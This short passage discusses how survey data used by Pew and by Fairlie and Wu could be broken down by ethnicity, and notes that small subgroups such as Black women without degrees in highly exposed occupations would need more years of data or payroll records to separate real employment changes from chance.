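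Pew used the same government survey as Fairlie and Wu, and it asks about race and Hispanic origin, so researchers could repeat both analyses by ethnicity. However, some groups in the survey are small, such as Black women without a degree in highly exposed occupations. To tell a real change in these women's employment from chance, researchers would need several years of data, or payroll records that include ethnicity.
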